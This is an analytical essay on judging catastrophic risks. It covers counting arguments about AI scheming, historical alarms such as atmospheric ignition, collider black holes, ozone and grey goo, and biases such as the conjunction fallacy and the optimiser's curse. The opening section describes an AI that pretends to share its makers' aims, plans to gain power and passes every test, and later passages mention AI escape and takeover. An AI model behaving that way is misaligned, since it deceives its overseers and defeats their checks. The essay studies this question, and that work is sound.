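Some warnings about AI use counting too. Gyges quotes a reference page by Yudkowsky which says that, if a mind can be described in a million bits, any claim that some possible mind has a certain property has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chances to be true. This is a reason to think that an intelligent AI with terrible goals is possible, but it isn't evidence of how likely anyone is to build one, since developers don't pick minds at random. They train AIs on human writing and usually start from methods that have already worked. Gyges goes too far in claiming that the belief in inevitable doom depends on this kind of counting and "always has", because Yudkowsky also gives reasons that don't involve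 counting minds, such as his claim that people will have only one chance to get a dangerous AI right.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a more specific argument, which Carlsmith discusses in a report on *scheming*, where an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. Many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while relatively few would make it behave well sincerely, so one might expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, we should expect neural networks to fail on examples they haven't seen, because there are far more ways to fit the training examples and get everything else wrong than to get the rest right too. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples, so training must favour some solutions over others. Alignment researchers have made similar criticisms.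 turntrout, who wrote a memo on the subject after reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, thinks the field rests partly on "fundamentally confused ideas".

The success of neural networks shows that counting alone can't tell us what training will produce, but it doesn't show that training favours honest AIs. Developers can measure how well a network does on new examples and change their methods if it does badly. A schemer would try to pass every such test, so its developers might not know they had anything to fix. Anyone who expects either honest AIs or schemers still has to say what in the training would favour one over the other when both behave the same way.

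## What past technological alarms and reassurances show

People often turn to history when nobody can inspect the mechanism behind a risk and no law of physics settles the matter. Sceptics point out that prophets have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years. People who warn of a new danger cite experts who declared something impossible shortly before somebody did it. Both sides have many examples, but neither usually says how it chose them.

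### The argument from failed alarms

Most predicted catastrophes haven't happened, so a new prediction should start with a low probability. Sceptics often add that the probability should stay low however good the new arguments sound, but this second claim needs more defence.

The sceptic's best defence is that false alarms come with persuasive arguments too. Suppose a hundred past warnings of global catastrophe all failed. By the rule used earlier for the saboteur's plans, the chance that the next one is right is 1/102, or about 1%. Now suppose that 90% of true warnings come with a persuasive argument, but so do 30% of false ones. Hearing such an argument triples the odds from 1:101 to 3:101, which is still only about 3%. To reach 50%, the argument would have to be about a hundred times as likely to accompany a true warning as a false one. So a sceptic may not need to find the flaw in an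 argument before discounting it, much as a physicist needn't find the flaw in a perpetual-motion machine before rejecting it. The sceptic's case is weaker, though, because a run of failed warnings doesn't rule out a true one the way a law of physics rules out perpetual motion.

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a cruder version. Somebody had posted a long thread about how people once feared coffee, and had concluded that fears about AI were misplaced too. Alexander replied that one might as well say that somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, so AI must be a fish. Everyone already knows that at least one alarm was false, so hearing about coffee tells them nothing new. (He adds that kings had feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and that some of them were.)

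Alexander points out that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. The coffee story may be meant to remind people of many other false alarms, but to use it as a rule of thumb, someone would have to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers. He suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. How people find their examples also matters. If someone looks for reasons to expect Russia to win a war and reports that it has good tanks, this tells us almost nothing, because any army is better than its enemy at something. The same fact would count for a little more if it had come up at random.

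Alexander then noticed the same fault in an argument he liked. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy a day before Leo Szilard thought of a way to release it. The story is a fair reply to anyone who is completely certain that superintelligent AI is impossible, but few people are that certain.

One of Alexander's readers suggested a better rule, that threats announced by people who gain from being believed usually come to nothing. With this rule, we at least know which alarms to count and why they might be false. But it would also apply to reassurances from people who gain from being believed, and someone would still have to count the cases to test it.

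### Choosing what to count

The 1% figure above came from counting past warnings of global catastrophe, which form a *reference class*. Any new case belongs to many reference classes, and the *reference-class problem* is that these often lead to different answers.

The resident's dam, for example, can be grouped with all dams, with earth dams, or with earth dams that nobody has maintained for forty years. The narrower groups resemble her dam more closely but contain fewer cases. If only ten dams closely match hers and none has failed, the failure rate for such dams could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten would survive about one time in twenty. A thousand dams without a failure would lower that limit to 0.3%, but most of them would be less like hers.

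People agree that a dam should be compared with other dams, but advanced AI fits several classes. It can be grouped with predicted apocalypses, none of which has happened, or with new technologies, most of which have done more good than harm. It can also be grouped with warnings from leading researchers in a field, or with encounters between more and less capable groups, which have often gone badly for the less capable. Choosing a class requires deciding which similarities matter, and the two sides disagree largely about that. Alexander points out that even the sceptics' usual examples don't form a single class, because people who warned of overpopulation or global cooling didn't say that everyone would die.

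It helps to choose the class of cases before looking at the outcomes, and then count them all. Hardly anyone has done this for technological alarms. Individual cases can't replace such a count, but they can show how a general argument and a detailed objection fared against each other.

### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. His general argument was that light nuclei fuse and release energy if they are hot enough, that air consists mostly of light nuclei, and that the bomb would be hotter than anything people had made. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he raised this concern with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory that built the bomb,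 took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as later saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

Bethe thought an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). So when physicists detonated the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, they couldn't strictly call ignition impossible.

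Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the detailed objection in a secret report in August 1946. The reaction they feared most joins two nitrogen nuclei and produces magnesium, a fast helium nucleus and 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The reaction could spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it. The air would lose energy mainly because electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and the X-rays escape through the surrounding air.

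They calculated both rates at each temperature and called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". Wherever they were unsure, they assumed the worst, for instance that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV and that energetic nuclei fused whenever they touched. At low temperatures the losses were thousands of times the gains. The factor fell as the air got hotter but never went below about 1.6, its value at a temperature of just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

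A factor of 1.6 isn't much, but the bomb also couldn't heat the air to 10 MeV. The reaction would have to begin in a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because the helium nuclei would escape from a smaller ball before giving up their energy. Heating the ball to that temperature would take more energy than a million Trinity explosions, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy could go into heating it. The air around a real explosion reaches a few million degrees.

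This objection rules out much more than one scenario, because if air loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, it doesn't matter what heated the air. But the three physicists admitted that there might be "some other less simple mode of burning", which amounts to a route they hadn't listed. They also said that their argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable.

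Some of that work followed. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that the results showed nitrogen fusing less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons, whereas the largest ever exploded was 50 megatons.

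The 1946 report gives a margin of safety against ignition, not a probability. To convert that margin into a probability, someone would have to estimate the chance that the calculation was wrong by more than the margin, as in the formula for flawed safety reports. The three-in-a-million chance often attributed to the physicists comes from a later magazine interview with Compton, whose account there is doubtful.

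### Black holes at CERN

In the dispute over particle colliders, critics proposed specific mechanisms and physicists answered with a general argument. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, note that some of these collisions exceed 100 trillion electronvolts (TeV), while the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could reach at most 14 TeV. If such collisions could make something that destroys planets, they would already have destroyed ours. The argument seems to work whatever that something is, so it appears to cover dangers nobody has thought of.

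*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal fight over the LHC, describes how the physicists' more specific answers kept changing. The safety case for an earlier American collider had treated black holes as impossible to produce. In 2001, theorists calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. A 2003 CERN study accepted this but said these tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this evaporation. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, and his co-author Ralf Schützhold called it an open question whether real black holes evaporate. Unruh complained that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

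Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that a black hole that didn't evaporate might destroy the Earth a little over five years after the LHC reached full energy. CERN asked a physicist at a Max Planck institute to comment, and he dismissed the calculation as invalid.

The argument from cosmic rays would have made all this unnecessary, but it had a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle nearly at rest, so whatever the collision makes flies on at almost the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of what they make may be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Giddings and Mangano found that this difference hardly matters for black holes with an electric charge, because matter slows charged objects down. The Earth would stop those of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. But a fast neutral black hole would hit only about one particle on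 its way through the Earth, and the Sun wouldn't stop it either. So the Earth could have survived any number of fast neutral black holes and still be in danger from a slow one.

Giddings and Mangano therefore needed denser targets. A white dwarf is the remains of a star, often with more than half the Sun's mass in a ball about the size of the Earth. A neutron star is far denser. Either could stop a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray, and the black hole would then consume the star. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

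To turn this into a proof of safety, Giddings and Mangano had to cover every size the extra dimensions might have. Extra dimensions would make gravity stronger at short distances, and how fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to normal. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is one or two ångströms across), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also made the least reassuring assumption at each uncertain point, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the white dwarf.

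A suspicious reader could compare CERN to the resident who moves from the flood to the foundation without becoming less sure. *The Black Hole Case* encourages this comparison by observing that all five members of the group CERN set up in 2007 to reassess the LHC's safety came from its own theory division. But the argument about white dwarfs doesn't assume that black holes evaporate, which the critics had questioned. It also could have failed, since finding no old white dwarfs would have been a reason to worry. The LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010 and has run close to its full energy since 2015. Rössler's five years have passed, and the LHC has produced no sign of a black hole.

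The general argument reached the right conclusion about the danger, but it gave the wrong reason why the Earth's survival ruled that danger out. People repaired the argument by taking one specific mechanism seriously and working through it step by step.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they must drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. The chlorine would then attack ozone, which shields the ground from that light:

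Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom used in the first, so one atom can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed a loss of ozone, and the size of the predicted loss depended on computer models with dozens of reactions. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7%. Its estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions better. Manufacturers could reasonably say that the danger was shrinking as the science improved.

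In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay in October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this. They left out reactions that take place on the surface of cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that these react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms in spring. Aircraft that flew into the ozone hole in 1987 found high levels of chlorine monoxide where the ozone was missing.

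In 1976 chemists realised that chlorine nitrate would tie up chlorine and so lower the predicted loss of ozone. This objection to the alarm was correct but incomplete, because in the clouds over Antarctica the same compound helped make the ozone hole possible.

People who think that scenarios only illustrate a danger can reasonably cite this case. Molina and Rowland expected the greatest losses at a height of about 40 kilometres, but the ozone hole opened at around half that height, much sooner than anyone expected and through different reactions. They were still right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. But that claim described a mechanism, with reactions that chemists could test in a laboratory, so people who demand a demonstrated mechanism could also have accepted the warning in 1974, even though nobody could yet say how large the loss would be. They would have been wrong to treat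 the estimate of 2 to 4% as a limit on the total loss, because it covered only the reactions in the models.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would have produced about 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first. Drexler worried that machines that could use ordinary matter as raw material might escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

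His general premise was that anything that can copy itself may spread exponentially, and bacteria show that such things exist. Critics attacked the mechanism. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine couldn't assemble things atom by atom because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. titotal's account of the tools that failed to release their carbon atoms later gave the stickiness objection some support. In 2000 Robert Freitas, who thought the machines were possible, calculated that they would give off a lot of waste heat. They would need about 20 months to consume the living world if they were to keep the warming to about 4 degrees, which would give people time to notice.

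A different kind of objection changed Drexler's own emphasis. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing with molecular machines would not require machines that could survive in the wild. A desktop factory, with its parts fixed in place and its power and special chemicals supplied from outside, would be simpler and more efficient, and it could not run wild. Somebody would have to make grey goo deliberately, which would be difficult and have little use. Phoenix and Drexler thought that new weapons and an arms race were more pressing dangers.

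Drexler withdrew the scenario in which grey goo happens by accident, which had accounted for much of the fear, but he didn't retract the claim that grey goo is possible. People who had worried about accidents should have become much less worried, while those who had worried about terrorists had less reason to change their minds.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defends the old worry about grey goo in passing, saying that something like it has already happened at least twice, at the origin of life and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These are good examples of self-copying things transforming a planet, but they took many millions of years, so they don't support Drexler's two-day timescale.

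Grey goo is a poor example of a failed alarm, although sceptics often use it as one. Nobody has built the kind of machine Drexler described, so the lack of a disaster is little evidence that such a machine would be safe. Similarly, the lack of a disaster before 1945 was little evidence about whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air, because none had been detonated.

### Experts who were too sure

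Reassurances, like alarms, can be wrong. In October 1903, less than two months before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb explained in a magazine why he doubted that flying machines would be practical. One of his arguments was that doubling a machine's dimensions multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight.

Newcomb's rule was sound, and it still limits the design of aircraft. It implies that a larger copy of a machine will be harder to get off the ground, but it doesn't imply that a machine big enough to carry a man will be too heavy to fly. The Wrights didn't have to enlarge a smaller machine part by part, and petrol engines had become much lighter for their power. Their aircraft could therefore fly without breaking Newcomb's rule, whereas a perpetual-motion machine would have to break the laws of thermodynamics.

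In September 1933 Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". In his experiments, scientists fired charged particles at nuclei, which repelled them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he thought of using neutrons, which have no charge and so aren't repelled. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, the reaction could keep itself going. Physicists in Chicago started such a chain reaction in December 1942. Rutherford's objection was correct for the method he knew, but he wrongly applied it to all other methods.

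Even after that, Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to the American president, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks people are wrong to cite this as a lack of imagination. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. According to Nielsen, the bomb was implausible to anyone who didn't know the new physics, since it works by bringing together two lumps of metal that are each safe to carry.

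The Castle Bravo test of March 1954, which Ord and colleagues use as an example of a faulty model, is a closer parallel to the calculations about the atmosphere. The model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel. Fast neutrons broke the lithium-7 apart and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

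The Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons, 2.5 times the predicted yield of about 6. An error of that size in the 1946 calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere would have exceeded its safety factor of 1.6. That doesn't mean the air nearly caught fire, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately exaggerated the fusion rate, and the bomb couldn't heat the air to the dangerous temperature anyway. But it shows why they were right not to rely on the safety factor alone.

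### The cases side by side

| Case | General argument | Detailed point against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air, 1942–46 | A hot enough bomb could start fusion in light nuclei | Air loses energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion supplies it | No ignition; nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed |
| Black holes from colliders, 2001–08 | Cosmic rays have already made anything a collider can make | Fast neutral black holes would pass through the Earth, while slow ones might stay | White dwarfs filled the gap; no black holes found |
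| Ozone, 1974–85 | CFCs carry chlorine to the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone | Better measurements cut the predicted loss from 16.5% to 2–4% | Spring ozone over Halley Bay fell by about a third |
| Grey goo, 1986–2004 | Self-copying machines could multiply exponentially | Factories don't need parts that can survive outside them | Nobody has built one |
| Newcomb on flight, 1903 | Weight grows faster than wing area | A new design with a light engine needn't copy a smaller machine | The Wrights flew within two months |
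| Rutherford on atomic energy, 1933 | Bombarding atoms uses more energy than it releases | Neutrons can start a chain reaction | Chain reaction in 1942 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing | Fast neutrons turn it into tritium | 15 megatons instead of about 6 |

Examples like these can refute a universal rule. The ozone case shows that a warning can still be right after critics have corrected its figures, and Newcomb's and Rutherford's mistakes show that an expert's general argument against a technology isn't always reliable. Teller's case shows that a detailed objection can defeat a frightening general argument.

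There may also be a pattern in which reassurances held up. Those of 1946 and 2008 did, and in both cases physicists had assumed the worst plausible value for every uncertain quantity. The ozone modellers and the designers of Castle Bravo used their best estimates and were wrong because they had left out important reactions. Rutherford dismissed every method after considering only one. It makes sense that a calculation with pessimistic assumptions would survive more surprises. But anyone who already knows the outcomes can find some pattern in seven cases, so this one needs testing on others.

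The table can't be used to estimate how often alarms come true. Writers remember these cases because they are dramatic or make a neat point, and a different seven could make either side look better. Even a fair sample of this size would settle little. If half of all such dangers ended in global catastrophe, four in a row would still pass without one about 6% of the time.

### Alarms that people acted on

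A count of failed alarms also includes disasters that people prevented. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the production of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which production had kept growing, and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. Because this loss didn't happen, some people now remember ozone as a scare that came to nothing. It is an example of Nielsen's point about warnings that avert the harm they describe.

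Defenders of a failed prediction can abuse this point by giving the warning credit for any disaster that didn't happen. One check is to look at what happened where people ignored the warning. Before 2000, programmers spent a great deal of money fixing software that stored years as two digits. One of Alexander's readers had expected serious damage from the many small businesses that did nothing, but it didn't happen. Their suppliers may have fixed the software for them, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. The evidence that action mattered is much better for ozone, because scientists can measure the chlorine in the stratosphere and watch it fall.

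### What survivors can count

An alarm about extinction differs from other alarms because nobody could record that it came true. Suppose a thousand planets each carry out four experiments, and each experiment has a 50% chance of killing everyone on the planet. About 62 planets will survive, and historians there will report that all four alarms were false, just as they would if the experiments had been harmless.

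Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. If there were also a thousand planets with harmless experiments, all of them would survive, and they would make up about 94% of the surviving planets. A survivor who began with no idea which kind of planet she lived on could then be fairly confident that its experiment was harmless. The philosopher John Leslie compared this reasoning to that of a man who survives a firing squad because every marksman missed. He should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have observed the alternative. Others reply that we could only have found ourselves on a surviving planet, so our survival is no evidence about the risk.

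Some evidence avoids the dispute. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before an accident could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, so they calculated that such accidents happen to a planet less than about once in a billion years. White dwarfs also provide evidence, because if cosmic rays had been destroying them, we would have survived and could see that the old ones were missing.

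## Studies of how people judge detailed scenarios

When people can't use physics or history to settle how likely a disaster is, they have to judge the arguments and stories in front of them. Psychologists have found that detail can distort these judgements in either direction. A good story can make an outcome seem too likely, and an incomplete list of the ways it could happen can make it seem too unlikely.

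### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of the students chose the second. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and think people make it because they judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how probable it is.

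The mistake was hard to get rid of. When the plain option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When 60 students could choose which description to bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake. Doctors also made it in their own field, usually ranking an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

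Two of the experiments were about disasters and political crises. In April 1982, one group of undergraduates estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a Californian earthquake.

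That July, Tversky and Kahneman tried something similar on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high, although this requires an invasion as well. (All four averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high estimates.)

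Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland could reasonably have raised her estimate of a break in relations once somebody mentioned it. So 0.14% may have been too low, rather than 0.47% too high. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, which is what we would expect with either figure.

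Tversky and Kahneman argued that scenarios help people imagine an outcome and see that it is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability. People tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and to underestimate that of an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. This is a reason to distrust smooth stories both about how an AI takes over the world and about how every safeguard works. The multiple-stage fallacy is the opposite mistake, because it makes an outcome seem less likely than it is.

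### Asking how many instead of how likely

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known critic of this research. He argues that many of these biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities, according to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer errors in judging combined conditions when asked for frequencies instead of percentages. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the men who met both conditions than for those who had had a heart attack. Only 25% of another group made this mistake when asked how many men out of 100 fit each description. The rate was 11% when students also had to estimate how many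 of the 100 were over 55 before estimating how many met both conditions.

Psychologists still disagree about how much asking for frequencies reduces the conjunction fallacy. In 2001 Kahneman ran experiments with Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, and Barbara Mellers acted as referee. Frequencies removed the fallacy in some versions of the problem but not in others, and Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about why. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this work in 2021 and concluded that frequencies don't eliminate the bias. Collins is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach but much less so to his attempt to discredit Tversky and Kahneman's findings.

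An unprecedented disaster has no past cases to count, but people can still imagine 100 possible futures. If they do, they will see that the futures in which an AI escapes and then takes over can't outnumber those in which an AI takes over. This helps them avoid contradicting themselves, but it doesn't tell them how many of the 100 futures end in a takeover.

### Causes missing from the list

Leaving out details can also mislead people. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Their tree for a car that wouldn't start had branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

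Researchers showed some people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, with several branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen by the probability of those causes. For example, if people who see the full tree give 40% to the causes missing from the shorter tree and 10% to other problems, people who see the shorter tree should give 50% to other problems. In the experiment, the share rose by far less than it should have, and people divided most of the missing probability among the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, although they must have known about missing causes such as ignition failure.

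This is a warning for anyone estimating unlisted routes, the quantity that made two people's estimates for the ship differ by a factor of eight. But everyone in the experiment knew that the car wouldn't start, and only had to judge how likely each cause was. In disputes about speculative risks, people also disagree about whether anything will go wrong.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *support theory*, published in 1994, covers both kinds of question. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Each description has some *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(*A*) is the support for *A* and *s*(*B*) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

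*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

*Unpacking* is Tversky and Koehler's term for replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities. It tends to increase support because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the others more noticeable.

Suppose the town council gives "the dam will fail" a support of 1 and "the dam will hold" a support of 9. It then puts the chance of failure at 10%. The resident lists overtopping, a bad foundation, piping and other causes, with supports of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. These total 2.2, so the council's estimate rises to 2.2/11.2, or about 20%. The engineer then lists ways the dam could survive, such as a dry spring or a repair in time, and the support for "the dam will hold" doubles to 18. The estimate falls back to about 11%, though nobody has learned anything new about the dam.

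In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking can lower an estimate instead of raising it if the examples are unusual. If someone warns about AI and illustrates the danger with diamond-like bacteria, some listeners may find the danger less likely than if they had heard no example.

Each side in a dispute about risk can use these experiments to accuse the other of bias. Sceptics can say that people believe in an AI takeover because the stories about it are detailed, and people who warn of one can say that sceptics overlook routes nobody has described. Both accusations are only undercutting objections, which challenge the reasons for a belief without showing that it is false. Tversky and Kahneman could call the answers about Linda wrong because they break a rule of probability, but putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% or at 20% breaks no such rule.

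### The optimiser's curse

People can also overrate the option that looks best among many, even if each of their estimates is as likely to be too low as too high. This is called the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose ten plans each have a 50% chance of working, and a planner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 65%, because the plan that received it probably had an error in its favour.

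Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational bidders adjust their bids to allow for this.

Yudkowsky uses the optimiser's curse to argue against elaborate plans for making AI safe. If researchers devise many complicated plans and choose the one that looks most promising, they may well have chosen it because they missed its flaws. A plan with many parts also gives them more chances to misjudge it, so it can look better than a simple plan that is just as good.

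titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, uses the same idea against the highest estimates of danger. If people estimate the chance that each of many threats will wipe out humanity and then worry most about the highest, they have probably overestimated that one. He wrote a simulation to find out by how much:

1. It generates 100 threats. The least likely have a probability of one in ten million, and higher probabilities are increasingly rare. Only one threat in ten exceeds one in a million, and one in a hundred exceeds one in 100,000.
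2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. About 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares the estimate with the truth.

In one run, the top threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of wiping out humanity, but its true probability was 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

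The errors in the simulation are very large because experts disagree so much. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Toby Ord published a well-known table of such estimates in his book *The Precipice*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that he meant them to show only "the right order of magnitude". If titotal is right, they may not be even that accurate.

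He also tried 50 threats whose estimates were off by about a factor of 10, and 50 others, more speculative, whose estimates were off by about a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top better-understood threat, but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rated the risk from AI at about 100 times the risk from nuclear war. titotal points out that someone who is much less certain about AI could accept both of Ord's estimates and still conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger.

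### What titotal's result depends on

The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to a factor of about 1,000 with only 10 threats, and it changes about 100-fold with each tenfold change in the typical error. By changing several assumptions at once, titotal could make the overestimate disappear or raise it to a factor of a trillion.

He acknowledges the model's weaknesses. He chose the distribution of true probabilities because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow a distribution of the same shape. But that shape describes how large earthquakes compare with small ones, which doesn't tell us how the risk from AI compares with the risk from asteroids. Nobody can check the model against past extinctions. He also left out the possibility that errors are correlated, which would weaken the curse. He calls the post a blog article rather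 than a rigorous scientific one, declines to put a precise number on the overestimate, and says that a threat can be worth preventing even if it wouldn't kill everyone.

The model's most important assumption is that the true probabilities vary much less than the errors in estimating them. Nine out of ten threats in the model have probabilities within a factor of ten of the minimum, while about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 100, so the highest estimate is bound to be mostly error. If real threats vary more widely, or if people can judge them better, a high estimate is much better evidence of danger.

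A simple correction shows how much depends on this. Suppose someone estimates a threat at 1%, but would have expected about one in a million for a typical threat. Working in powers of ten, her estimate is −2 and her starting point is −6. If both the true values and her errors follow bell curves on this scale, she should move from −6 towards −2 by the fraction

*V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance of the true values (the square of their standard deviation) and *E* is the variance of her errors. If threats typically vary by a factor of 10 and her errors by a factor of 100, *V* is 1 and *E* is 4. She should move one fifth of the way, to −5.2, or about six in a million. If threats vary by a factor of 100 and her errors by only a factor of 10, she should move four fifths of the way, to −2.8, or about 0.16%. Both answers take full account of the optimiser's curse, but one is about 250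 times the other.

The argument against safety plans has the same gap. It gives us a reason to be less confident in whichever plan looks best, but we can't say how much less without knowing how widely the plans really differ and how well researchers can judge them. Someone can consistently use the curse against both plans and threats, trusting the best-looking plans less and fearing the worst-looking threats less.

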